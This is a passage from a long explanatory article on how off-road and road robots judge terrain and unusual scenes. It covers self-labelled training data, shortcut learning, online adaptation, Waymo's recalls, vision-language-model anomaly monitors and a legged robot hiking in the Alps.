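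Jia and colleagues measure bumpiness by dividing the root-mean-square vertical acceleration over a tenth of a second by the vehicle's speed, because the same ground shakes a faster vehicle harder. A reading of 3 m/s² at 3 m/s therefore counts as equally bumpy as 1 m/s² at 1 m/s. WayFASTER, an earlier learned system, measures slip by dividing the robot's actual speed by its commanded speed. A robot that reaches only 1 m/s when commanded to go 2 m/s has a traction of 0.5.

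Human driving can also supply the labels. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) recorded about four hours of expert driving and trained a network to assign penalties to terrain so that the route with the lowest total penalty would resemble the expert's. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because the software infers the penalties from the expert's behaviour.

Self-made labels have the advantage of capturing slip, sinking and the give of soft ground. *SAM-VTP* notes that shape and surface type cannot express these properties. *FLINT* (2026) compared several ways of training the same camera-based system in a field test in mixed forest and gravel, keeping the route, day and planner fixed. The best self-labelled versions needed fewer human interventions than one trained on human labels.

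However, the labels depend on the robot that made them as well as on the terrain. A patch that a heavy tracked vehicle records as smooth could stop a small wheeled one. *DGT-Map* points out that the labels can also depend on the direction of travel. A ledge that only jolts a robot on the way down may be impossible to climb on the way back.

### The examples that never get recorded

A careful driver steers around logs, holes and trees, so recordings of the drive contain thousands of examples of good ground and hardly any of bad. *SyNeT* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result, in which the robot's own track is labelled traversable, everything else is unlabelled, and real failures are rare.

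The training data show P(safe | x, driven), the chance that ground with appearance x is safe given that someone chose to drive on it. The planner needs P(safe | x) for all the ground in view, including the parts a driver would have avoided. The two probabilities can be very different. If a driver crosses 10,000 patches without trouble, a model that labels every image "safe", even one of a tree trunk, makes no errors on the training data.

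Treating all undriven ground as unsafe causes the opposite problem. A two-metre-wide vehicle that drives once along a ten-metre-wide track leaves 80 per cent of the track untouched, so the model would learn that most of a good track is dangerous. Some methods therefore extend the "safe" label to areas that look like the driven path and treat the rest as probably unsafe. Kim and colleagues object that the rest still contains plenty of traversable ground. Extending the label can also mark unsafe ground as safe, because visual similarity is often a poor guide to traversability in truly unstructured terrain, as Capezzuto and colleagues observe.

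*CATNAV* (2026) notes that collecting labels by contact can be dangerous in hazardous places, which makes driving into hazards on purpose a risky way to fill the gap. Kim and colleagues instead use image generators to add rocks, logs and tree stumps to a fifth of the training images, and label the added objects as non-traversable. They report that this made two existing learning methods more robust across several datasets. The approach is sensible for obstacles that someone thought to add and that a camera can see, but a log under tall grass is hard to anticipate and hidden from the camera.

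### Grass read as a wall, and trees read as open ground

In a field comparison published in November 2025, Jia and colleagues tested three navigation systems on a small wheeled robot with a stereo camera and lidar. The first was a geometric system that combined slope, step height and curvature. The second, WayFASTER, was trained on self-labelled data. The third was the researchers' own system, TRAIL, which uses predictions of both the ground's shape and its bumpiness. Each system had three attempts at each of five courses, which were about nine metres from start to goal. All the training data came from a different robot that had driven over dirt, paving, tall grass and roots but had not purposely hit any trees.

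| Course | Main difficulty | Geometric | WayFASTER | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Tree trunks and roots | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| II | Tall vegetation | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| III | Both | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| IV | Tree trunks and roots | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| V | Both | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

The geometric system treated tall vegetation as an obstacle and failed every attempt on the courses that had it. WayFASTER failed every attempt on the courses where trunks and roots were the main difficulty, and even on the vegetation course, its two failures were collisions with a thin tree. These failures are unsurprising, since its training data contained almost no examples of a tree stopping a robot.

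The totals of 13 against 4 overstate how much of this is due to terrain judgement. The geometric system lost two attempts on course I mainly because its planner kept switching between passing a tree on the left and on the right. TRAIL also has a different planner, which works out the whole local path before refining it. In a simulated grassland, Jia and colleagues gave TRAIL's geometric costmap to a planner of the type the other systems used, and that planner never reached the goal in three runs. They also had to write the geometric system themselves because no public code was available. The two kinds of failure are still convincing, because they match how each system works.

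The same researchers tested the systems in a simulated forest, running each one three times on each of eight paths. WayFASTER treated a fallen log as traversable, while the geometric system found no way through because it classified the surrounding grass and bushes as obstacles. WayFASTER also drove into a dead end formed by rocks. Most of the rocks in the forest, unlike those in the training data, were covered with leaves and looked just like the ground. The geometric system reached the goal in 15 of 24 runs, WayFASTER in 9 and TRAIL in 23.

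### The log that looked like a drop

Lidar might still pick up the shape of a rock under a thin layer of leaves. In *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots*, published in October 2026, Číhala, Sarga and colleagues tried a harder case, a real log in tall grass. Their robot moves on four flippers, short tracks that can each tilt up or down to climb over things. Most controllers for such robots set the flipper angles from an elevation map.

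The lidar beams did not penetrate the grass, so the map showed the top of the grass as the ground. The log was missing from the map but had left a gap in the grass. The map-based controller treated this gap as a drop and lowered the front flippers to climb down. The flippers slid under the log and the robot got stuck.

The map therefore showed a raised obstacle as a dip. More caution about high ground would not have helped, because the error was in the measured surface itself. The controller was not weak, since it had scored best of all the autonomous ones when the robot crossed a wooden pallet using its onboard map.

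With the researchers' own controller, the robot crossed the log without an elevation map. The controller measures the body's tilt and adjusts the flippers to keep the body level. If the robot is commanded to move faster than 0.1 metres per second but its position varies by less than 2 millimetres over half a second, the controller treats it as stuck and pushes all four flippers down to lift the body.

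Číhala and colleagues show one crossing with each controller, which demonstrates how the failure happens but not how often. Reacting to contact worked because the robot could climb this log, but it would not keep a robot out of a deep hole under the grass. Even in ordinary use, a controller with no view of the terrain ahead can raise the body only once the obstacle is underneath.

### Hazards that have no height

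Some hazards that are clearly visible to the camera don't appear in the elevation map. In *What the Elevation Map Cannot See*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a box, a fallen bottle, a phone and a water spill in front of a humanoid robot and built a lidar map of the scene. The box was clear, the bottle was hard to tell from noise, and the phone and the water did not show up. The phone was 1.4 centimetres thick and the spill had practically no height, so there was too little height difference for a slope or step calculation to detect.

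They then trained two walking controllers. One received only depth images, and the other also received colour images and general-purpose visual features. Both learned to imitate the same "teacher" controller, which had perfect maps of height and hazards in simulation. On the real robot, each made five attempts on each of three floor surfaces. The depth-only controller touched a phone or spill in all 15 attempts, while the colour controller did so in 2 of 15. The colour controller completed 8 attempts without a fall, a contact or a step outside the corridor.

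The difference is large, but the test was small. In simulation on uneven ground, the colour version finished only 51 per cent of its runs, against 94 per cent for the teacher with perfect maps. It had also trained on these types of hazard. The results show that colour can reveal hazards that height measurements miss, but they don't show that a robot would recognise a flat hazard it had never met, such as thin ice.

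### When colour stands in for firmness

Appearance can also mislead a model. A model learns whatever cue best predicts the right answer in its training data, but that cue may not predict it under other conditions. This is called shortcut learning. A network trained in one park in July may tell grass from soil by a shade of green or the texture of dry earth, both of which will have changed by November.

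Zhou, Xu and colleagues, in *A Dataset and Experimental Study towards Visual Terrain Classification with OOD Challenges*, measured how much accuracy can fall on unfamiliar ground. They drove a robot around Peking University in autumn, by day and in the evening, and collected 7,202 images of ten surfaces, including grass, asphalt, gravel and soil. They split these into training and test sets in four ways. When both sets came from the same drives, the network classified 98.9 per cent of the test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 88.1 per cent when the sets came from different drives in the same areas, and to 68.2 per cent when the surfaces also looked rather different. It was 45.8 per cent when the training and test images for some surfaces came from different areas.

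The network often mistook grass for gravel or soil. Two other network designs did little better, at 48.1 and 49.2 per cent, so the choice of network was not the main problem. The hardest split changed both the place and the light, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The results do show that a score of 99 per cent on images from familiar drives is a poor guide to how well a network will perform in a new field.

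A small example shows why more training on the same data would not help. Suppose a robot learns to predict traction in a dry summer. Brown ground is firm dirt with a traction of 0.95, and green ground is loose grass with a traction of 0.70. The model has two inputs: b, which is 1 for brown and 0 for green, and s, which is 1 if the surface has a wet sheen and 0 if it is dry. It predicts

traction = 0.70 + 0.25b + w·s,

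where w is the effect of wetness. Everything in the training data is dry, so s is always 0 and any value of w fits perfectly. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes w by an amount proportional to s. If w starts at 0, it stays there.

In autumn the robot arrives somewhere new, where the brown track is wet mud with a true traction of 0.3. The model predicts 0.70 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.95. At a commanded speed of 2 metres per second, the planner calculates that crossing 100 metres of mud will take 53 seconds and a 130-metre detour over grass will take 93, so it picks the mud. The crossing actually takes 167 seconds, and the robot may not get across at all. The lidar data doesn't correct the prediction, because the mud is as flat as the dirt was.

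Jia and colleagues had a similar problem when they ran TRAIL outdoors for 370 metres. People had to intervene eight times, five of them because the wheels slipped on wet ground. The researchers attribute the slipping to the robot's tyres, which could not grip even when the commands were cautious. They also suggest adding wet ground to the training data.

### Learning from the ground just driven

One pass through the mud would correct the model in the example. The robot would record b = 1, s = 1 and a traction of 0.3, and the only value of w that fits is −0.65. Several recent systems update their models this way as they drive.

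de Miguel, Beltrán and colleagues (2025), in *I Move Therefore I Learn*, take the idea literally: ground counts as traversable only if the robot has already crossed something like it. A person first steers the robot around. For each patch it crosses, a network compresses the colour and height into 32 numbers, and the software groups similar patches into clusters. It then scores new ground by its distance from the nearest cluster.

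On a university campus, the four-legged robot first walked only on a paved path and then crossed some grass. The researchers scored the maps with F0.5, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises marking bad ground as good more heavily than the reverse. While only the path counted as traversable, their method scored 0.72 and two existing methods scored 0.37 and 0.20. After the robot had crossed the grass, the scores were 0.92, 0.95 and 0.99 respectively. The first comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers defined the correct answer by where the robot had been. The existing methods lost points for marking the grass as traversable, even though the robot can walk on it.

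This caution lowered the method's score on a simulated hill. The robot had driven only along the path, so the method rejected the slopes on either side and scored 0.2, while the other two methods scored above 0.94. A new route that included some of the slopes raised its score to 0.757. In a simulated forest, where surface colour and tree shadows made the path hard to pick out, it scored only 0.475, though this was still the best of the three. *Off-Road Navigation Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Schmittle, 2025), a thesis from the University of Washington's RACER team, describes the trade-off more generally, with over-optimism leading to dangerous decisions and over-pessimism to needlessly long routes.

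*SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024) needs much less guided driving. Its all-terrain vehicle uses DINOv2, a network that other researchers trained on a huge collection of ordinary images. DINOv2 turns each part of a picture into a list of numbers, and parts that show similar kinds of things tend to get similar numbers. The robot is therefore less likely to judge ground by colour alone, because mud and dry dirt may have different numbers before it has touched either. But the numbers don't indicate which one is safe, so the robot still has to find that out.

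As the vehicle drives, the software stores the visual features of the ground under the tyres together with the speed and the measured roughness. It predicts the roughness of new ground from stored patches with similar features, and the prediction becomes less certain as the similarity falls. The penalty for driving over a patch includes this uncertainty. With a cut-off at the 90th percentile and a bell-shaped distribution, the penalty is the predicted roughness plus about 1.75 times the spread. If two patches both have a predicted roughness of 0.3 but spreads of 0.02 and 0.2, their penalties are about 0.34 and 0.65, so the vehicle will choose the patch with the more certain prediction.

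SALON adapts within seconds. An earlier system called TerraPN needed about 25 minutes, and Young says retraining RACER's software takes a day. Sivaprakasam and colleagues report that SALON navigated kilometre-scale courses about as well as methods trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data.

They also acknowledge that a robot learning from roughness can learn only about things it can physically drive on, so safe driving will never show it how rough a tree is. To address this, they have a person click once on a tree in an earlier image, which permanently stores its features as very rough. The system also treats ground unlike anything in its reference features as impassable. It may be worth having the robot touch mud at the edge of a track to learn about it, but that approach is no use for deep water or a cliff.

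Jia and colleagues tested SALON's terrain model in their simulated forest, using a planner they wrote because the original was not public. The system reached the goal in 4 of 24 runs. The model correctly marked a rock in open grassland as something to avoid, but it could miss leaf-covered rocks and trees in darker parts of the forest. The planner may account for some of the failed runs, but the missed obstacles are still to be expected, since a single click on a tree in good light gives little information about a tree in deep shade.

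### Forgetting the old terrain

Continual updating can also erase what the robot learned earlier, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the robot keeps only its latest 1,000 samples and records ten a second. After 100 seconds on grass, it has no samples left from the gravel road it drove on before, and it has to learn gravel again when it returns.

SALON instead discards a sample from the most common combination of terrain type and speed, so samples from a long stretch of grass mostly replace other grass samples. In three test drives, this kept the memory more varied, with an average difference between stored samples 21 to 38 per cent higher than when the oldest sample was discarded. Driving from gravel to grass and back and counting the mistakes would be a more direct test.

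A robot can also get examples of a new place without driving there. Schmittle used ordinary videos filmed by people walking, tracked points on the ground backwards through each video to recover the walker's route, and trained the robot's perception and planning on those routes. He reports performance comparable to training on data from robots. This reduces the need for expensive driving, but walkers avoid hazards, so the videos contain few examples of them, as with a careful driver's recordings. Walkers' routes can also cross obstacles, such as logs, that would stop a vehicle.

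### Filling in ground the robot has not seen

All these methods judge ground the sensors have at least partly measured. TravSUITE also predicts the ground hidden behind bushes or between sparse lidar points. Triest and colleagues trained it to take early, sparse data and predict the fuller map that later measurements produced, much as Frey and colleagues trained RoadRunner. Unlike RoadRunner, TravSUITE also predicts general visual features and learns its traversal costs from the expert's driving.

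The prediction brought the planned routes closer to the expert's. The average gap shrank by 21 per cent on recordings from an unused part of the main test site, but by only 9 per cent at a second site, where the ground was less familiar.

A full-size all-terrain vehicle then drove around a 1.4-kilometre course in the snow. With a simpler network that did no filling-in, it needed four interventions and averaged 4.33 metres per second. At one point the network rated vegetation outside the camera's view as easy to cross, and the vehicle drove into a dead end. With TravSUITE using filling-in and a cautious risk setting, the vehicle needed one intervention, hit nothing and averaged 4.49 metres per second.

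The improvement was three fewer interventions on one course, at the site where much of the training data came from. A version with filling-in and a simpler, partly hand-designed cost formula also needed only one intervention, although that one was a collision. It was also faster, at 5.23 metres per second. Filling-in probably helped. There is less evidence that the risk setting did, and most of it comes from a set of traffic cones on the trail.

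The training data contained no cones. Without the risk setting, TravSUITE gave them a low penalty and planned a path through them. With the setting, it gave more weight to the worst outcomes, as X-Racer does. Because the cones' predicted penalty was uncertain, this raised it enough that the vehicle steered around them into the grass.

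## Familiar objects in situations the robot does not understand

TravSUITE steered the vehicle around the traffic cones but could not work out why they were there. They might have marked a washed-out bridge, in which case the grass beside them would have been no safer than the trail.

### A traffic light on the back of a truck

Cones on a trail can be a semantic anomaly, which is a combination of familiar things that changes their meaning. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a scene as anomalous if any two objects in an image, oᵢ and oⱼ, have a relation R(oᵢ, oⱼ) that is not in C, the set of relations that are normal in traffic. The paper's example is a truck carrying traffic lights. Both are common on roads, but "carried on" is not a normal relation between them.

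Suppose a car follows this truck at 72 km/h, 30 metres behind. The object detector outputs "truck" with 98 per cent confidence and "traffic light" with 95 per cent, and both labels are correct. The planning software has a rule that the car must prepare to stop at a traffic light unless the light is green. The light on the truck is not green, so the car brakes in moving traffic. The detector lists objects and their positions but does not mark the light as cargo.

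Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, collected 12 publicly reported situations that autonomous vehicles had failed to handle on real roads. In one, a maintenance truck carrying unlit traffic lights caused premature stops.

A programmer could fix this mistake by having the software track the light's distance. A traffic light at the roadside would get 20 metres closer every second, while the one on the truck stays 30 metres ahead. On a mapped street, the software could also check whether there is a signal at that spot. But a stop sign printed on a roadside billboard doesn't move with the traffic, so only the map check would catch it. In another of Loukas and colleagues' cases, lines of salt from a truck looked like lane markings. Engineers can write a rule for each case once they know about it, but a robot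 in unfamiliar terrain will meet cases that nobody has written a rule for.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) labels a scene and the vehicle's action together as "normal" or "anomalous", because some unusual scenes require no change in driving. A car should drive straight past a stop sign on a billboard, and braking for it would be an error. But the car has to stop for a pressurized fire hose across the road, even though the hose looks like flat debris. For a robot off-road, this is more useful than labelling the scene alone, because almost every scene there is unusual in some way and most are harmless.

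People can also place misleading objects or signs on purpose, and Adejumo and colleagues include adversarial projections among their ten categories of scenario.

### Seeing a cue, understanding it and remembering it

To respond correctly, a robot has to detect the cue, interpret it, and keep a record of it after it leaves view. A failure at any step can lead to the same wrong move, but each kind of failure needs a different fix. For example, a better camera won't help a robot that detects the cones but can't interpret them.

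The best-documented failures come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which has to report safety defects to NHTSA. Its cars drive on streets the company has mapped.

A self-driving car can detect a flooded road and still fail to stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted in May, a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the recall covered 3,791 robotaxis and followed an incident in San Antonio, Texas, in which a flood swept away an empty car. The flood may have been hard to distinguish from a puddle, for which slowing down is the right response, because cameras and lidar mostly measure the water's surface rather than its depth.

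According to NHTSA, Waymo had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps by 20 April as an interim remedy. An off-road robot can also wait for better weather, but in unmapped terrain nobody has marked the low crossings.

When robotaxis enter closed freeway lanes, it can be harder to tell which step in the software failed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes 13 incidents in April and May 2026. Six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into construction zones. Seven in the San Francisco area drove between the cones marking closed lanes and entered active construction. This suggests that the software treated the cones as separate obstacles with free road between them, much as a costmap does. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: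 the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, a car could recognise a closed lane and still enter it to avoid another hazard.

On 16 June, Waymo began a software update meant to detect construction zones and keep its cars out of them, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the regulator's record. Freeway service resumed in the summer, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, but the problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the later filings on the car site AutoSpies, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None of these 11 caused a collision or an injury, according to Waymo. The June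 update evidently did not cover every kind of closure. It may still have reduced the rate of incidents, but the published accounts don't give the number of closures the cars handled correctly.

California then barred Waymo from its freeways. In one incident behind the ban, a robotaxi tried to drive past a patrol car during a rolling roadblock, a police manoeuvre in which a patrol car with flashing lights weaves across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused when first encountering a rolling roadblock but staying behind the patrol car anyway.

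A crash on 8 May 2026 illustrates the problem of memory. According to AutoSpies, one of the officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled the robotaxi to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The site infers, probably correctly, that the software dropped the instruction once the officer was out of view. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, also says that the car had followed the officer's directions before something blocked its view.

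Software could store the officer's order as a "held by officer" state that ends only when the officer waves the car on. But if the officer leaves while a bus is blocking the view, the car could wait indefinitely. Ending the state after ten seconds would prevent this, but the car could then move too early if a slow truck blocked the view for longer. Off-road, the robot may have to remember a cue for much longer, because a sign at the start of a track can warn of a missing bridge five kilometres further on.

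Stopping and then moving too soon is not always a memory problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The signal had not ended, so storing it for longer would not necessarily have helped.

### What these cases show about unmapped terrain

Waymo filed the two recalls for closed lanes and hand signals on 19 November. It finished updating the software for hand signals on 6 November and has stopped all freeway trips in the United States while it works on the closed-lane problem. A spokesperson told Engadget that such recalls are "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars have 92 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or worse injuries than human drivers do, and 92 per cent fewer crashes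 with pedestrians.

These are the company's own figures. They don't conflict with the recalls, because a car can be much safer than a human driver overall and still respond badly to a scene that most people would understand. An injury rate covers every mile driven, most of them ordinary, and the 11 closed-lane incidents would not affect it because nobody was hurt.

The incidents also happened under conditions that should favour the robot. Waymo's cars had maps, and engineers design cones, closure signs and flashing lights to be noticed. Off-road warnings are less standard, such as a branch laid across a track, tape around a tree, or tyre marks that go into a river and don't come out. Software that misreads a standard road closure is unlikely to do better with those.

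The records don't show how often an off-road robot would fail. Such a robot will seldom meet a police officer, and it can usually stop without blocking anyone. A map may even have contributed to the closed-lane incidents by showing a lane as open when it was closed that night. Still, the cases show that a detailed map and good sensors are not enough for a vehicle to understand a scene.

### A model that describes the scene

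Engineers are trying to supply this understanding with a vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on images and text and can describe a scene and answer questions about it. Its training data come largely from the internet and include many pictures and descriptions of odd loads, closed roads and warning signs. The model may therefore have learned about situations that never occurred in the robot's training drives.

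*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model works as a safety check. An encoder cuts each camera image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A second network converts these lists into the form that the model uses for words. The model processes the patches together with a written prompt, such as a question about whether the scene violates normal driving expectations. It generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a one-word answer such as "Anomaly" takes less time than a paragraph of explanation.

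The VLM in this design monitors the same scene as the driving software. It does not steer, but it can hand control to a simpler backup system, for example one that stops the car. Other designs prompt the model for the action the scene requires, such as "stop" or "wait", and compare it with what the vehicle does.

### How well the models spot what is wrong

*CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models can find anomalies in 361 everyday photographs from Reddit, 309 of which contained at least one. Each model's score was its F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported anomalies that were real) and recall (the share of real anomalies that the model reported). OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored highest, at 57 per cent.

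When Bhagwatkar and colleagues told the models what each anomaly was and asked why it was odd, every model explained more than 80 per cent correctly. The models therefore often had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it when interpreting the picture. They also tend to interpret a scene in the most probable way, which is a disadvantage when the task is to find something improbable. They did better on anomalies that people rated as surprising or severe, which is encouraging for safety. However, the photographs were not road scenes, and the models are now old.

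GPT-4o also reported anomalies that weren't there. In one picture, it said a chair was missing when every place had one. Of 86 invented anomalies, 44 per cent came from misperceiving the image, 49 per cent from faulty reasoning about ordinary things, and the rest from both. When a prompt made the model reason in several steps, 68 per cent of the remaining inventions came from misperceiving the image, since more reasoning can't correct a description that is already wrong.

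SAVANT, a system developed by Brusnicki and colleagues, has the model describe a road scene before judging it. It uses four prompts to get descriptions of the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects, and the weather and light. A fifth prompt gives the model the image and all four descriptions so it can judge whether the scene is anomalous. The researchers tested SAVANT with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 1,000 real driving images, half of them anomalous. The model found 62 per cent of the anomalies when given a plain yes-or-no question. With SAVANT's prompts it found 90 per cent, and its overall accuracy rose from 73 to 88 per cent after automatic tuning of the wording. Models small enough to run easily on a vehicle gained little or nothing from the extra prompts.

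The researchers therefore used SAVANT to label thousands of images, had people correct many of the labels, and trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the results. It reached 94 per cent accuracy with a single question. That figure may not hold in a new place, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Adejumo and colleagues measured such a drop in their own monitor. After extra training, it scored 93.6 per cent on new versions of scenarios it had trained on, but about 73 per cent on entirely new ones.

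Results on video are weaker. In March 2026, Runwal and colleagues ran NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1-7B on clips from a British hazard-perception practice test for learner drivers. It detected 51 of 66 hazards (77 per cent recall) but also raised 84 false alarms in 180 ordinary cases, so only 38 per cent of its alarms were correct.

Their safety analysis calls for at least 80 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall. They consider the precision target met, but the 82.8 per cent they cite comes from a test on still images of road damage, in which the model missed more than half the damage. In the video test, which is closer to the intended use, the model met neither target.

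The same experiment shows why overall accuracy can mislead. When the researchers stored the model's numbers in a 4-bit format called NF4 to save memory, its accuracy on video rose from 60 to 69 per cent, but it now detected only 7 of the 66 hazards. Accuracy rose mainly because the model answered "normal" more often.

### Comparing the required action with the actual one

The monitor that Adejumo and colleagues published in November 2026 uses the second design, which compares actions. It shows a VLM two and a half seconds of video, ending before the outcome is visible, and the VLM chooses to continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this choice with the car's actual motion. If the VLM chose "stop", for example, the car passes only if it stopped or waited.

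A car that slowed for a flooded lane without stopping would fail this check if the model had interpreted the flood correctly. The crash of 8 May would be harder to catch. The right answer was "wait", and a car that moved off would fail the check for that answer. But if crossing traffic hid the officer for the whole two and a half seconds, the model would have had no reason to choose "wait". Without some record of earlier scenes, the monitor lacks the same information as the car.

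The researchers tested the monitor with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026, on 235 artificial video clips from 15 groups of scenarios. The car behaved wrongly in 110 of the clips. The monitor classified 83.0 per cent of the clips correctly, compared with 74.5 per cent when the same model classified each whole video directly. The monitor missed 25 wrong actions, down from 51 with the direct method, but raised 15 false alarms, up from 9.

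The monitor's errors were unevenly spread. In a nearly identical version, the model caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, such as a picture of a stop sign, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard with an unusual appearance. Ignoring a real hazard is usually the more dangerous mistake. Half of that version's 42 errors came from a single group of scenarios involving a mural, and another 16 came from fine distinctions, such as between stopping and creeping forward.

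Understanding the scene was harder than comparing actions, which was done correctly in 180 of the 181 cases where the model had chosen an acceptable action. The gain from 74.5 to 83.0 per cent is less certain than it looks, because the researchers used these same clips to choose the prompt from more than 30 wordings. The two methods also differed in several ways, so the test can't show which change helped. Artificial clips may contain visual quirks that a real camera would not record.

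Newer models have improved only slightly at this task. On 72 of the clips, Qwen3.8-27B chose exactly the right action 31 times, compared with 30 for Qwen3.6, 29 for Qwen3.5 and 18 for NVIDIA's driving-tuned Cosmos3-Nano. When the models had to judge the whole clip directly, Qwen3.8 did worse than Qwen3.6. None of these studies tested the largest commercial models of late 2026. Those may well do better, but a robot would normally need a network connection to use them.

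### Late answers and false alarms

A correct answer is useful only if it arrives in time. A robot moving at 10 metres per second travels 20 metres while it waits two seconds for an answer. If it can brake at 4 m/s², it needs another 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres to stop, so the hazard has to be recognisable in an image taken at least 32.5 metres away.

| Monitor | Recall | Precision | Time per answer | Distance at 10 m/s |
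|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVANT's specially trained small model | 91% | 97% | 0.08 s | 0.8 m |
| Runwal and colleagues, video | 77% | 38% | 0.49 s | 4.9 m |
| SAVANT with five prompts | 90% | 87% | 17.8 s | 178 m |
| Adejumo and colleagues, two stages | 77% | 85% | 46.9 s | 469 m |

The tests used different material, so the recall and precision figures should not be used to rank the methods. The times also depend on the computer. Adejumo and colleagues ran their monitor on recorded video with a data-centre processor, and they do not claim it is ready to run on a moving vehicle. A robot can gain time by slowing down as soon as a quicker check, such as a statistical novelty score, flags the scene as unfamiliar.

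False alarms are a bigger problem than the table suggests, because anomalies are rare on a real drive but made up half or nearly half of the test cases in every study except Runwal's. SAVANT's small model raised a false alarm on about 2.8 per cent of normal images. If one image in a thousand showed a real anomaly, the model would find 91 of the 100 anomalies in 100,000 images and raise about 2,800 false alarms. Only about 3 per cent of its alarms would be correct, compared with 97 per cent in the test. A robot that stopped for each alarm would make little progress and could block traffic on a busy street, as robotaxis did during a power cut in San Francisco.

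Runwal and colleagues suggest waiting for several alarms in a row before acting. If errors were independent, requiring three alarms would cut false alarms in their video results from 47 to 10 per cent of ordinary cases. It would also cut the share of hazards detected from 77 to 46 per cent and add at least another second of delay. But the errors are not independent, because an odd shadow that misleads the model in one frame is likely to be there in the next, so false alarms would fall by less.

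### A robot that read signs in the Alps

In *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild*, Miki, Schmid and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model (VLM) a larger role. Their four-legged robot ran a system called ROAM, which used the model to decide which kinds of ground to prefer and which to avoid. The study appeared in November 2026, but the robot's hikes used GPT-4 Vision, which OpenAI has since withdrawn.

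Every ten seconds, the robot sends the VLM its camera images and a description of what it can climb. The model returns a list of things in the scene with a risk score for each, such as 0.1 for a path, 0.5 for grass and 1.0 for a lake. A separate segmentation network, which runs six times a second, finds the pixels that match each item on the list. The software adds the risks to an elevation map, and two learned controllers choose the route and the footholds.

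The VLM does not have to measure anything, which is sensible because it measures badly. Miki and colleagues compared ways of planning a path across 27 photographs. When the VLM gave the path as pixel coordinates, at most 71 per cent of it lay on safe ground, compared with 90 per cent for a straight line to the goal. When the VLM supplied only labels and risks and an ordinary planner drew the path, 99 per cent was safe.

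On a campus course, a sign warned of road work and told walkers to keep off the path. The robot moved to the grass, then returned to the path after a second sign announced the end of the work. A system that used only the shape of the ground led the robot into the construction site. In another test, a mannequin lay on the floor in the robot's way. ROAM avoided it in all ten attempts, while the shape-based system hit it every time. With the mannequin in random poses, ROAM touched it lightly in three of ten attempts.

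Reading the signs required extra engineering. The main camera has a 198-degree view, and the software shrinks each image to 640 pixels across before sending it to the VLM. If the view is spread evenly, a half-metre sign ten metres away is only about nine pixels wide, too small to read. A fast detector therefore looks for signs constantly, and when it finds one, the robot pauses and sends the VLM a separate picture of it.

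The robot also needed a memory, so the VLM writes a short summary of the situation with every answer, and the next prompt includes the last three. When the construction sign was in view, the model raised the risk of the path. Without the summaries, it soon lowered the risk again once the sign had left the picture, but with them the warning persisted. Text notes are a simple remedy for the kind of failure that apparently caused Waymo's crash in May, though a car at an intersection could not wait ten seconds between updates.

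The researchers then took the robot on two hikes in the Swiss Alps, one of 10.1 kilometres near Zermatt and one of 2.4 kilometres around the Seealpsee, a lake. It walked without help for 96.7 per cent of the time on the first hike and 97.5 per cent on the second. People intervened five times. The researchers attribute four interventions mainly to the segmentation network, one to a turnstile that the robot couldn't fit through, and none to the VLM's judgement.

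At one construction site near Zermatt, the VLM correctly rated a fence as high risk, but the robot walked into it because the segmentation network failed to detect it in the image. ROAM calculates a pixel's risk by multiplying each label's risk by its probability and adding the results. If the network gives a fence pixel a 10 per cent probability of being "fence" (risk 1.0) and a 90 per cent probability of being "path" (risk 0.1), the controllers receive a risk of only 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19 for that pixel.

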